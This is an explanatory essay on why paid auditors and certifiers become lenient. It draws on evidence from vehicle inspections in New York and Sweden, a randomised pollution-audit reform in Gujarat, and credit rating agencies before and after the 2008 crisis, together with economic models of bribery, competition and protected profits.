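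The average garage carried out about 600 tests a year, so having many customers did not by itself make garages strict. This would make sense if each false pass was very unlikely to be detected. In 2010 the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, affecting about 1.5% of garages, and one garage can issue many false passes in a year. Neighbouring garages may also have been able to watch each other, which Bennett and colleagues note should have made crowded areas stricter. Any such effect was too weak to outweigh the wish to keep customers. They also caution that garages choose where to open, and that their results do not firmly establish cause and effect.

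New York's rules may have made leniency unusually attractive to garages, because they could not compete on price and each customer might also pay them for repairs. Sweden avoided both problems when it ended its state monopoly on vehicle inspection in 2010. Its inspection stations set their own prices and are not allowed to repair cars or sell parts. According to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021), parliament expected prices to fall and traffic safety standards to remain high.

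Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, examined 22.5 million Swedish car inspections from 2010 to 2015 and found that stations in more competitive markets passed a larger share of cars. They allowed for permanent differences between stations, so a district's lasting advantages, such as wealthier owners with better cars, cannot explain the result. They also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on changes in competition that have no separate connection to the pass rate. Both methods gave a positive effect of competition on the pass rate. An earlier version of the study, in Habte's *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (2018), notes that Sweden ranked third internationally for the rule of law. Careful regulation did not remove the effect there, so it may be hard to remove anywhere.

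A rising pass rate can also mean that stations have stopped failing good cars. The New York comparison of older and newer cars is evidence against this explanation, but it is harder to rule out in Sweden. Competition also benefited Swedish drivers. Habte found that stations with more competitors had longer opening hours, and that having more stations close to home was worth about 100 kronor to the average car owner.

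### Buying honesty with protected profits

Competition can also make an inspector's business less valuable, so that it has less to lose. Habte cites a model by Branco and Villas-Boas in which firms under strong competition follow rules less carefully for this reason. A government could respond by protecting auditors' profits.

*Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors* (1989) uses a model of tax evasion to argue for restricting competition among auditors. The government shields auditors from competition, for instance through licensing exams, limits on advertising or fixed prices, and threatens to revoke the licence of any auditor it catches helping a taxpayer to cheat. This threat lets it keep taxpayers honest at a low rate of auditing. Suppose a taxpayer offers a bribe of 50. If a licence is worth 1,000 in future profits, the auditor refuses as long as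 the chance of losing it is above 5%. If competition cuts the licence's value to 200, the chance has to be above 25%.

New York fixed the price of a test and could revoke licences, but new garages kept opening. About 40% of them stopped testing within a year. A licence that so many owners soon give up is unlikely to be worth much, so the threat of losing it is weak.

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, studied certifiers whose profits depend on their reputation. In his model, a new producer arrives each period with one item, whose quality is between 0 and 1. Buyers learn the quality only after paying. A certifier can test the item at a cost *c* and publish the result for a fee *p*, or take a bribe and certify the item as perfect. Buyers who discover a false certificate never trust that certifier again.

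Producers buy an honest certificate only if their quality is at least 2*p*. Items below this level have an average quality of *p* and sell for that price without a certificate, which is exactly what a producer at the cut-off would have left after paying the fee. The certifier therefore expects a profit of (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) per period. A producer with a poor item could sell it for 1 with a false certificate and for *p* with none, so he will pay a bribe of up to 1 − *p*. The certifier stays honest if its future profits are worth at least as much as the bribe:

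[δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) ≥ λ(1 − *p*).

Here δ is the discount factor, and λ is the share of the bribe's value that the certifier receives. A bribe paid as extra business, for example, is worth less to the certifier than it costs the producer.

Honesty thus requires a fee well above cost. Strausz shows that the fee may have to exceed the one a monopolist would choose for profit alone, because a higher fee also reduces the bribe producers are willing to pay. This happens only in a narrow range of δ. If testing costs nothing and bribes lose no value, the monopolist's preferred fee of 0.25 keeps it honest when δ is at least 0.857. The fee that best sustains honesty, about 0.29, lowers this threshold only to 0.854.

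His result about competition matters more in practice. Certifiers who share a market each expect only part of the future profits, but a bribe is worth as much to them as before. Dividing the future profits in his condition by the number of certifiers roughly shows the effect. With δ = 0.95 and the same costs, a single certifier can stay honest at a fee as low as 0.06, two equal certifiers need at least 0.12, three need at least 0.22, and four cannot stay honest at any fee. In Strausz's model, price competition leaves a single certifier in business, charging the lowest fee that buyers still find credible.

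This seems to contradict the earlier finding that higher fees do not help, but Strausz's producers leave after one sale, so they cannot threaten to take future business elsewhere. Higher profits therefore only strengthen the auditor's reason to be honest. Strausz warns that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the American law of 2002 that separated auditing from consulting, may encourage capture because it reduces the future income that an honest auditor can expect. That would be true of consulting work that an auditor wins through its general reputation. But a company under audit can withdraw the consulting work it gives its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

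One drawback of a monopoly is that no competitor can contradict the auditor. In Strausz's model, only buyers expose a dishonest certifier, and they always discover the truth, but people who rely on a pollution audit may never do so. An honest monopolist may also test too little. In Celik and Strausz's *Informative Certification* (2026), a monopolist profits most by drawing out as much as possible of what sellers already know about their products and restricting the collection of new data on quality. Pollrich and Wagner's *Informational opacity and honest certification* suggests a way to reduce capture without relying on market concentration. A certifier that publishes less precise results limits the bribes it could demand, though its readers also learn less.

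### Owners with a stake in both auditors

An auditor's owner may also hold a smaller stake in its rival. The following calculation, which extends the two-auditor game of Kofman and Lawarrée and does not come from their paper, shows how large that stake can be before exposure stops paying. Suppose that the owner of auditor 1 also holds a share *s* of auditor 2, and that the client offers each auditor a bribe *B*. If both auditors lie, the owner receives *B* from one and *sB* from the other. If auditor 1 exposes auditor 2, the owner receives the reward *R* but bears a share of the punishment *P*. Exposure pays only if

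*R* + *s*(*B* − *P*) > *B* + *sB*, or *R* > *B* + *sP*.

With *R* = 60, *B* = 50 and *P* = 60, *s* must stay below 10/60, or about 17%.

The same stake can make lying attractive even when auditor 2 is honest. Auditor 1 takes the bribe and suffers the punishment, while auditor 2 collects the reward for exposing it. The owner's net gain is *B* − *P* + *sR*, which is positive once *s* passes the same 17%. Raising only the reward, to *R* = 100, makes lying profitable for the owner at any stake above 10%. If the reward and the punishment are both 100, both limits rise to 50%.

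When an investor owns part of two competing auditors, the ratio between the stakes determines whether the investor gains if one auditor exposes the other. An investor with 30% of auditor 1 and 3% of auditor 2 gains when the first exposes the second, but an investor with 5% of each loses, because exposure halves the two firms' joint income. A low cap on every stake, like the one European law applies to competing rating agencies, therefore leaves this conflict of interest in place and works mainly by keeping the investors who have it too small to influence the reports.

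The calculation treats the punishment as a financial loss to the firm. If the person who lied goes to prison instead, someone who owns a stake in the rival doesn't share the punishment, so the stake no longer discourages them from exposing the lie.

A stake in the client has a similar effect. If the client has 100 to hide and pays both auditors a bribe of 50 to stay silent, it is left with nothing. If auditor 1 exposes it, the client loses the 50 it paid auditor 2. An owner of auditor 1 who holds a share *t* of the client therefore gets 60 − 50*t* from exposure and 50 from silence, and prefers silence once *t* exceeds 20%.

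### More monitors, smaller auditors

A cap on market share makes room for more auditors, and so more potential monitors, but leaves each with fewer clients. If *m* equal auditors share *N* clients, each has *N*/*m*, and the chance of detection must exceed *m*/*N* to keep them honest. In a market of 60 clients, this threshold is 3.3% with two auditors, 10% with six and 20% with twelve.

Adding auditors leaves each with fewer clients to lose, so it helps only if the chance of detection rises at least in proportion. That chance may not rise at all if a regulator always sends one auditor to check another, because each report gets a single check however many firms there are. A larger pool makes silent agreements harder to sustain, but in the earlier example with a reward of 100, it takes at least eleven firms to break one. If eleven firms share 60 clients, each has only five or six, and the chance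 of detection has to exceed about 18%. Some of those firms would also be newcomers looking for clients, like the garages that responded most strongly to competition in New York.

Small auditors depend on their clients because the clients can dismiss them. If a regulator assigns auditors to clients and pays them from a common fund, an auditor of any size can refuse a client's demands without losing future fees. A cap on market share then does much less harm, though an auditor could still accept a direct bribe if it thought nobody would check.

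## Environmental audits in Gujarat: assigned auditors and repeat measurements

In 2009 and 2010, Gujarat's pollution regulator let Duflo and colleagues test such an arrangement in an experiment with 473 plants. They assigned auditors to about half of the plants, paid them from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

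### An audit for less than the cost of measuring

Gujarat's audits began with a 1995 lawsuit by farmers against the state government for letting industrial waste flow into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds evaluations of development projects, including the one in Gujarat.) The High Court responded by ordering yearly third-party audits of heavily polluting plants to make up for weak inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which had too few staff to regulate about 20,000 plants.

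An auditor had to visit each plant in three seasons, take air and water samples and have a certified laboratory analyse them. For a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, this cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Yet plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants both said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. At these prices, an auditor who did all the work would usually have lost money, and many apparently skipped measurements and made up the readings.

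On paper, the penalties for inaccurate reports were severe. The board could decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report and void its reports on other plants. Each audit team had to renew its certificate every two years and was limited to 15 plants and to three consecutive years at any one plant. But hardly anyone went back to a plant to repeat a measurement, so the chance of exposure was low and the size of the penalty mattered little. Auditors also still had a reason to be lenient despite the three-year limit, because other plants would be keen to hire an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

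The board distrusted the reports and barely looked at them. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because nobody used them. In 2010 the court refused, and told the board not to let the data "collect dust in the archives", according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016). The board did punish plants when it had evidence of its own. In the year before the experiment, it cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and cut off utilities to about 10%, so an honest audit report could lead to heavy penalties for the plant.

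### What the researchers changed

A random draw put 233 plants in the treatment group and 240 in the control group, which stayed under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues made four changes for the treatment group.

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not use another.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of measuring and left a small profit.
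- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The average payment stayed at 45,000 rupees in the second year, and each auditor's pay depended on how they ranked for accuracy. An auditor could earn more by being more accurate than the others, but greater accuracy across the whole group did not raise their total pay. If they had all agreed to distort their readings equally, they would have lost no fees, though any one of them could have earned more by breaking the agreement.

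Back-checking 20% of visits is likely to catch a team that cheats habitually. A team with 15 plants makes 45 visits a year, and the colleges would repeat about nine of them. If the team falsifies a third of its visits, the chance that all nine checks land on honest ones is (2/3)⁹, or less than 3%. Emissions vary from day to day, so a single discrepancy proves little. The researchers therefore scored auditors on an average over nine pollutants.

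Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at some control plants. The researchers did not pass these results to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay, so the results showed how auditors reported when they had no reason to expect a check.

### How the readings changed

The table compares auditors' reports with back-checks of the same plants in the final season. "Just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit. Particulates are fine particles in smoke.

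| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants within the limit, plant chose its auditor | 85% | 56% |
| All pollutants within the limit, assigned auditor | 67% | 62% |
| Particulates just under the limit, plant chose its auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Particulates just under the limit, assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. With assigned auditors, the share fell to about 5%.

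The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit but the back-checks did not, so plants aiming there to comply as cheaply as possible do not explain the pattern. The back-checks also found more plants far below the limit than the auditors had reported. A client has no reason to pay for a report that makes a clean plant look worse, so these auditors probably found it cheaper to write down a safe figure than to measure. Some of the false readings therefore look more like the shallow auditing that Ehrmann and Prinz describe than like bribery.

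Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, which would make even an honest auditor's reading lower than the back-check. This may explain part of the gap, but it is hard to see how it would put so many readings in the narrow band just below the limit.

### The same auditor under both systems

Audit firms volunteered for the treatment group, so more honest firms might have been more likely to join. The researchers could test this because some firms worked under both systems at once, 9 out of 42 in the first year and 15 out of 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at an assigned plant than at a plant that had hired it. The difference across all firms was 15 points, so which firms volunteered does not explain the result.

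Audit firms with the same certificate and training reported differently depending on who had chosen them and whether anyone would check their work, so licensing only trustworthy auditors is unlikely to solve the problem. Extra income doesn't explain the difference, since a firm could have spent the money on better work at all the plants it audited.

The evidence is weaker on the strictest measure, which subtracts the back-check from the auditor's reading of the same pollutant. On average, control auditors reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low (a standard deviation measures how spread out readings are). The treatment reduced this gap by 0.21 standard deviations across all firms and by an estimated 0.15 within the same firm. If the treatment had no effect, chance would produce a within-firm difference that large about 12% of the time. A firm with several teams might also have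 sent its best people to the assigned plants, although that would be a response to the new incentives.

### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would keep much of its value despite the checks. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the laboratory work would still be tempted to skip it.

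Treatment auditors already reported higher pollution in the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy. When accuracy pay began, their readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, after allowing for trends. Accuracy pay started for all treatment auditors at the same time, so this comparison is not experimental, and something else may have changed in early 2010. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms reported more accurately at control plants, where the client still chose and paid them, if they had recently had a plant back-checked.

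Protected profits, which keep the certifier honest in Strausz's model, probably explain little here. The treatment fee was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but an auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them spent about 26,000 rupees more. On these averages, an auditor who made the switch was about 5,000 rupees worse off per plant, and so had little extra profit to lose.

### What happened to pollution

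About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the treatment group than at control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion report on the project, reports biochemical oxygen demand, which measures how much oxygen waste takes out of the water. The average was about 300 milligrams per litre at control plants and 150 at plants in the treatment group. The limit was 30 for plants whose waste received no further treatment elsewhere.

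The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up much, and they were the most likely to be penalised. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. The average reduction also depends on a few very dirty control plants. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

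Roughly three plants in ten filed no audit report, and the reform did not change this. Some said the rules did not apply to them. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty control plants chose not to file.

In a parallel trial, the researchers more than doubled government inspections at randomly chosen plants, from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The board cited these plants more often but imposed hardly any more of its costly penalties. In a preliminary analysis, pollution fell by 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. That is about half the effect of the audit reform, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

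### Who checks the back-checkers

The researchers hired and paid the back-checkers. The engineering colleges audited a more polluting class of plants and never the ones in the sample, so they could not easily trade favours with the auditors they were checking. In a permanent scheme, the same colleges and auditors would deal with each other year after year. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might then start to collude with auditors, which could reduce the benefits. The experiment lasted only two years, so it could not test this.

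The researchers also advise against saving money through rare checks and heavy penalties, partly because rare checks are easier to corrupt. At a rate of 2%, the team with 45 visits would face about one back-check a year and could protect its record with one bribe. At 20%, it might need nine bribes. Regular checks cost money, and the researchers put the extra cost at about $580 per plant a year, including $180 for the back-checks. They value the fall in pollution at over $7,000 per plant, but the estimate is so uncertain that they cannot rule out a net benefit of zero.

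Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because a second engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later and expect a roughly similar result. Two accountants, by contrast, may honestly disagree about whether a customer will ever pay a debt. Assigning auditors might still help in financial audits, because it removes a reason to please the client. But auditors need time to learn a company's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than one year at a time.

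This kind of check only partly works for carbon offsets. The project that sells the offsets chooses and pays its verifier, who certifies how far emissions have fallen below what they would otherwise have been. Suppose a factory emits 60,000 tonnes, claims that it would otherwise have emitted 100,000, and sells credits for the difference. A back-check can test the 60,000 figure but not the 100,000. If the factory would really have emitted 70,000 tonnes, three quarters of the credits represent no reduction, even though every measurement is correct. An assigned verifier would have less reason to accept the inflated figure, but even an honest verifier will approve it if the offset programme's rules permit it.

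### What Gujarat and India adopted

Gujarat adopted the random assignment and the fixed fee, but not the back-checks. The board's leaders approved all three in 2012. Because the audits existed by court order, they also needed the High Court's consent, which came only in 2015. The board issued the new guidelines on 23 January that year, according to 3ie. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can decide who audits which plant, as J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains. (J-PAL is a research network to which the experimenters belong.)

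In 2019, however, officials were still reviewing audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only a few suggestions "which were practicable". 3ie thinks the reason may have been a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

The board had made auditors less dependent on their clients without making bribes much more likely to be detected. The effect of this reduced version of the reform is hard to measure because the software covered the whole state, leaving no control group.

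Regulators in two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the Gujarat model but made no changes. Neither state had third-party auditors to assign. A later randomised trial in the Gujarati city of Surat tested a market in pollution permits that relied on sensors transmitting live readings. J-PAL reports that plants in the market cut their emissions by 20% to 30%. Plants outside the market had the sensors too, so the trial shows the effect of trading permits rather than of changing who measures emissions.

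India's national government included random assignment of auditors in its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025. The National Productivity Council, a government body, is to certify the auditors and monitor their performance, according to Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit*. In June 2026 the environment minister described third-party audits as mandatory for industry, according to ANI's *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). The rules leave fees and the method of payment to later guidelines, according to the *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* (2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues for paying auditors from a pool, as in the Gujarat experiment.

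When an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails if the officer gives written reasons and a senior official approves. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises this rule for replacing one opaque decision-maker with another. The rule also gives a plant with a damaging audit a reason to bribe the officer. The article suggests that regulators could instead review a random sample of audits, a check similar to the back-checks that Gujarat left out. The rules do not require audit reports to be published, so people living near a plant may have no way to compare its audit with what they can see and smell.

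## Credit rating agencies: competition, shopping and European ownership rules

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, on a scale from AAA down to D. Two or three agencies often publish grades for the same bond, so any investor can see where they differ, a comparison that Gujarat's pollution audits lacked. Yet before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the largest agencies agreed on AAA ratings for a vast quantity of securities, many of which they later downgraded.

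### How borrowers came to pay

The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, who could pass them on to people who hadn't paid. In the early 1970s, the agencies began charging issuers, the companies and others that sell bonds. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite the observation that cheap photocopying spread at about the same time. By 2008, Standard & Poor's (S&P) was charging companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most transactions, with a minimum of $67,500. At that rate, the fee for rating a $500 million bond could reach $212,500.

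Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. To measure the effect of this change, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The increase saved issuers roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

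S&P raised its ratings to Moody's level only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had been correcting a general tendency to rate too strictly, that would not explain why only these ratings rose.

Regulation also kept the number of agencies small. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, created a category of agencies whose ratings counted under its rules. According to *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), seven firms initially qualified, mergers reduced them to S&P, Moody's and Fitch, and the SEC admitted no newcomer until 2003.

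### How an issuer shops

Shopping is easiest in structured finance, where a bank pools loans and sells claims on the payments in tranches, with holders of the senior tranche paid first. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, describe how bankers obtained ratings for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of this kind. The banker proposed a structure, heard each agency's preliminary view and argued with the analysts. If one agency remained too strict, the banker could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep its opinion secret. Agencies typically received their full fee only if the rating was published.

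A few bankers also controlled most of the business. In an SEC sample of subprime mortgage deals that Bolton and colleagues cite, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the total. An agency that annoyed one of them risked losing many future deals. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran a CDO team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse only one especially questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

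Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds are less able to shop for ratings. Moody's and S&P rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, because they can work from published accounts. A bank selling a structured product can prevent an unsolicited rating by withholding the details of the underlying loans.

Economists distinguish shopping from catering. In pure shopping, all agencies give their honest opinions and the issuer publishes only the favourable ones. In catering, an agency changes its opinion to win the issuer's business.

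### Why a second agency can make things worse

Bolton and colleagues model both. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, and bad ones default with probability *p*. An agency's test gives the right answer with probability *e*. The agency names its fee, tests the investment and proposes a rating, and the issuer then decides whether to buy it. Trusting investors take published ratings at face value, while sophisticated investors allow for the issuer's and the agency's motives.

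Only good ratings sell. An agency whose test comes out bad can still earn its fee *f* by proposing a good rating, but it risks exposure if the investment defaults, which happens with probability *ep*. If exposure would cost it future profits of *K*, catering pays whenever

*f* > *epK*.

If *e* is 0.9 and bad investments default half the time, the agency stays honest as long as its future profits are more than about 2.2 times the fee. If a boom reduces the risk of default to 10%, those profits have to be more than 11 times the fee. Booms also tend to bring in more trusting investors, who raise the fee an issuer will pay for a good rating. In one respect the model makes honesty easier to sustain, since it assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied.

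Ratings shopping causes trouble even if no agency lies. Suppose that half of 100 investments are bad, and that each agency is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| | Investments that appear good | Of these, actually bad |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 50 | 5 |
| Two agencies, issuer publishes only good ratings | 59 | 9.5 |
| Two agencies, both ratings always published | 41 | 0.5 |

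The agencies disagree about 18 of the 100 investments. The two ratings cancel out, so each of these investments has an even chance of being bad. But a trusting investor sees only the good rating and believes the chance is just 10%. The issuer can therefore charge a high price that only trusting investors will pay, and they buy too much. Sophisticated investors guess that a second rating is missing and buy nothing, though they would have bought some at a fair price.

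For this reason, Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies can leave the market worse off than one would. This requires enough trusting investors, because nobody can profit from shopping if every investor accounts for it.

A second agency could still help if it made catering less attractive. It reduces the fee for a good rating, since a second good rating adds less than the first, but it also reduces the future profits that an agency would lose if exposed. In a two-period version of the model, these effects cancel out, so an agency caters under the same conditions with or without a rival. If reputation is instead worth a fixed amount, two agencies may tell the truth where one would not, and competition is then better. This is possible only if there are few trusting investors.

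In the model, shopping and catering would bring no gain if issuers had to buy and publish both ratings. But the agencies would earn the same fee for careless work. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the three large agencies raised this problem by requiring issuers of structured products to pay for an agency's initial analysis whatever it concluded. Bolton and colleagues think this requirement reduces the temptation to cater, but warn that an agency paid in advance might put no effort into its tests. They therefore also want a regulator to supervise the agencies' methods.

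### What happened as Fitch grew

Fitch was once much smaller than its two rivals, Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied widely between industries, and Becker and Milbourn used this variation to measure how competition affected Moody's and S&P's ratings. They calculated Fitch's share from about 1.1 million ratings issued between 1995 and 2006, and controlled for general trends over time and permanent differences between industries.

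Fitch's rivals gave higher ratings where Fitch had grown more. A difference of one standard deviation (14 percentage points) in Fitch's share was associated with an average increase of 0.19 steps in a company's rating, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step, such as from A− to A. After controls for each company's finances and other lasting characteristics, the estimate fell to about one in nine and became less certain. Ratings also explained less of the variation in bond yields, the returns investors demand, where Fitch had grown more.

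Companies that S&P rates below BBB− have a speculative grade. They were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with better ratings when competition from Fitch was weak, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was strong. The sample contains only about 190 defaults, so these ratios are probably less reliable than the results for rating levels.

Shopping does not explain the pattern, because issuers could not stop Moody's or S&P from publishing a rating. The bonds that Fitch rated also tended to have slightly lower ratings from the other two, the opposite of the pattern across whole industries. Fitch did not grow mainly in industries where defaults were hard to predict, since accounting ratios predicted defaults just as well in the industries where it grew. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition most likely reduced the future profits that made it worthwhile to protect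 a reputation, the mechanism in Strausz's model of certifiers. An inaccurate bond rating may take ten or twenty years to show, so those profits must be large enough to deter inaccurate ratings despite the delay.

However, Bae, Kang and Wang found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), which added controls for unobserved differences between industries. The effect may also depend on which agency is the newcomer. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after gains by DBRS, a smaller agency that appears to have been relatively lenient. Becker and Milbourn also cite research on insurance companies, where the arrival of S&P as a second agency improved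 the ratings. It therefore seems unsafe to assume that every new agency lowers standards.

Fitch's growth gave some issuers a new way to shop for ratings. Until July 2005, an index that many bond investors followed used the lower of Moody's and S&P's ratings, so a bond rated just above the investment-grade boundary by one agency and just below it by the other counted as junk. The index then began to use the middle of the three agencies' ratings, which meant a favourable rating from Fitch could raise such a bond to investment grade. Griffin and colleagues cite later research that found some signs of shopping near the boundary.

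### Agencies that matched a more lenient rival

Griffin and colleagues studied 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated AAA by only one of the two. Investors had treated two ratings as a sign of quality and accepted lower returns on AAA tranches that had them. The finding suggests that shopping was not the whole problem, because if it were, securities with two AAA ratings should have been safer than those with one.

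An earlier study, *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) by Benmelech and Dlugosz, found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, as simple shopping would predict. It covered a wider range of structured products, and its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. More than 80% of its tranches had two or three ratings, and the authors doubted that shopping could explain the whole collapse.

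Griffin and colleagues collected the assumptions that two agencies had used in their models for 716 CDOs, to see how the agencies could agree and both be wrong. The agencies' published ratings were nearly always identical, but their estimates of the probability that the underlying loans would default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults would move together differed by 57%. When applied to the same model, the two sets of assumptions produced AAA tranches that differed in size by 10.5%.

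When the agencies' models disagreed on how large an AAA tranche could be, the stricter agency departed from its own model. If Moody's assumptions allowed a tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P approved about 7% more than its own model justified. When S&P was more lenient, Moody's added about 3.5%. The agencies did not discuss deals directly. Each learned about the other's work mainly from bankers, who wanted higher ratings and could choose what to leave out.

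Adjustments by both agencies predicted later downgrades. If S&P had had good reasons for its adjustments, such as information that its model left out, larger adjustments should not have led to worse results. S&P also downgraded a CDO by more where it had originally considered the loans riskier than Moody's had. The original disagreement was therefore informative, but the agencies had removed it from the published ratings.

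None of this requires a secret agreement, since each agency could have concluded separately that it would lose the deal if it stayed stricter than its rival. For an investor, though, the result was much the same as collusion, because the second agency repeated the first agency's rating instead of testing it.

### A rival paid by investors

Egan-Jones, a small agency, entered the market by selling its ratings to investors instead of charging the companies it rated. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Afterwards S&P's ratings responded more closely to changes in the company's credit risk, and changes in its ratings carried more information.

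Fitch and Egan-Jones both gave investors another opinion to compare with S&P's, but only Fitch could take an issuer's fee away from S&P. Egan-Jones made S&P's mistakes easier to notice without giving issuers a more lenient agency to hire. This may explain why the two studies had opposite results. The evidence from Egan-Jones has a weakness, because the agency chose which companies to cover. It may have picked companies when investors had already begun to worry about them and S&P would have paid more attention anyway.

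Being paid by investors does not by itself make a rating agency more accurate. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict than Egan-Jones's and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often. A monitor can apparently improve the work of an agency better than itself if it notices some things sooner and has no reason to keep quiet about them.

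### Opening the files to rivals

The SEC tried to let agencies that had not been hired rate structured finance products too. Under its amended Rule 17g-5, which took effect in June 2010, an arranger must post on a password-protected website whatever information it gives the agency it hires. Other registered agencies can read it and publish their own ratings, so the arranger can no longer block an unsolicited rating by withholding information.

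Hardly any such ratings followed. Agencies sometimes published critical comments on deals that rivals had rated, but a comment commits an agency to less than a rating does. The rule gives agencies evidence but no reward like the one in Kofman and Lawarrée's two-auditor game. An agency that analyses a rival's deal pays for the work itself, and the arranger it embarrasses may be about to choose an agency for the next deal.

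The rule even adds to the cost, because the SEC requires an agency that opens the files of ten or more securities in a year to rate at least a tenth of them. This requirement is meant to prevent agencies from using the website only to watch their competitors. An agency that opens the files of 50 securities may have to produce five ratings that nobody has agreed to pay for.

### The plan to assign raters

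In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a more radical change, an amendment from Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker that would have created a board with an investor majority to choose the agency that gave each structured product its first rating. Issuers could still have bought further ratings. The final Dodd-Frank Act, passed that July, told the SEC to study the idea and then adopt it unless another system would work better. The SEC reported in December 2012 and held a public discussion in May 2013, but never adopted the plan. Griffin and colleagues noted in April 2013 that some observers already expected little reform.

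Assigning rating agencies to deals would have removed one reason to please the banker, just as assigning auditors in Gujarat removed one reason to please the plants they audited. The effect would have been weaker than in Gujarat, where plants in the experiment could not hire a second auditor of their own. A banker unhappy with the assigned agency could have added two friendlier ratings from other agencies, and the assigned agency might still have wanted to be hired for one of those extra ratings on the next deal.

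The board would also have struggled to judge the agencies' accuracy. A bond can take years to default, and one default is little evidence of whether a 2% estimate of the risk was right. If the board had compared ratings across agencies and given more work to those that agreed with the rest, it would have encouraged the matching that Griffin and colleagues found in CDOs. It would have been safer to compare each agency's record over hundreds of securities, but the results would have arrived too late to affect many of the people who had made the ratings.

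### Europe's limits on ownership

The European Union's 2013 rules cover the owners of rival rating agencies as well as the agencies' clients. An investor that owns at least 5% of one agency may not own 5% or more of another, sit on the other agency's board or appoint members to it. Holdings through diversified funds, such as pension funds, are exempt from the 5% limit if the investor has no significant influence over the fund's business.

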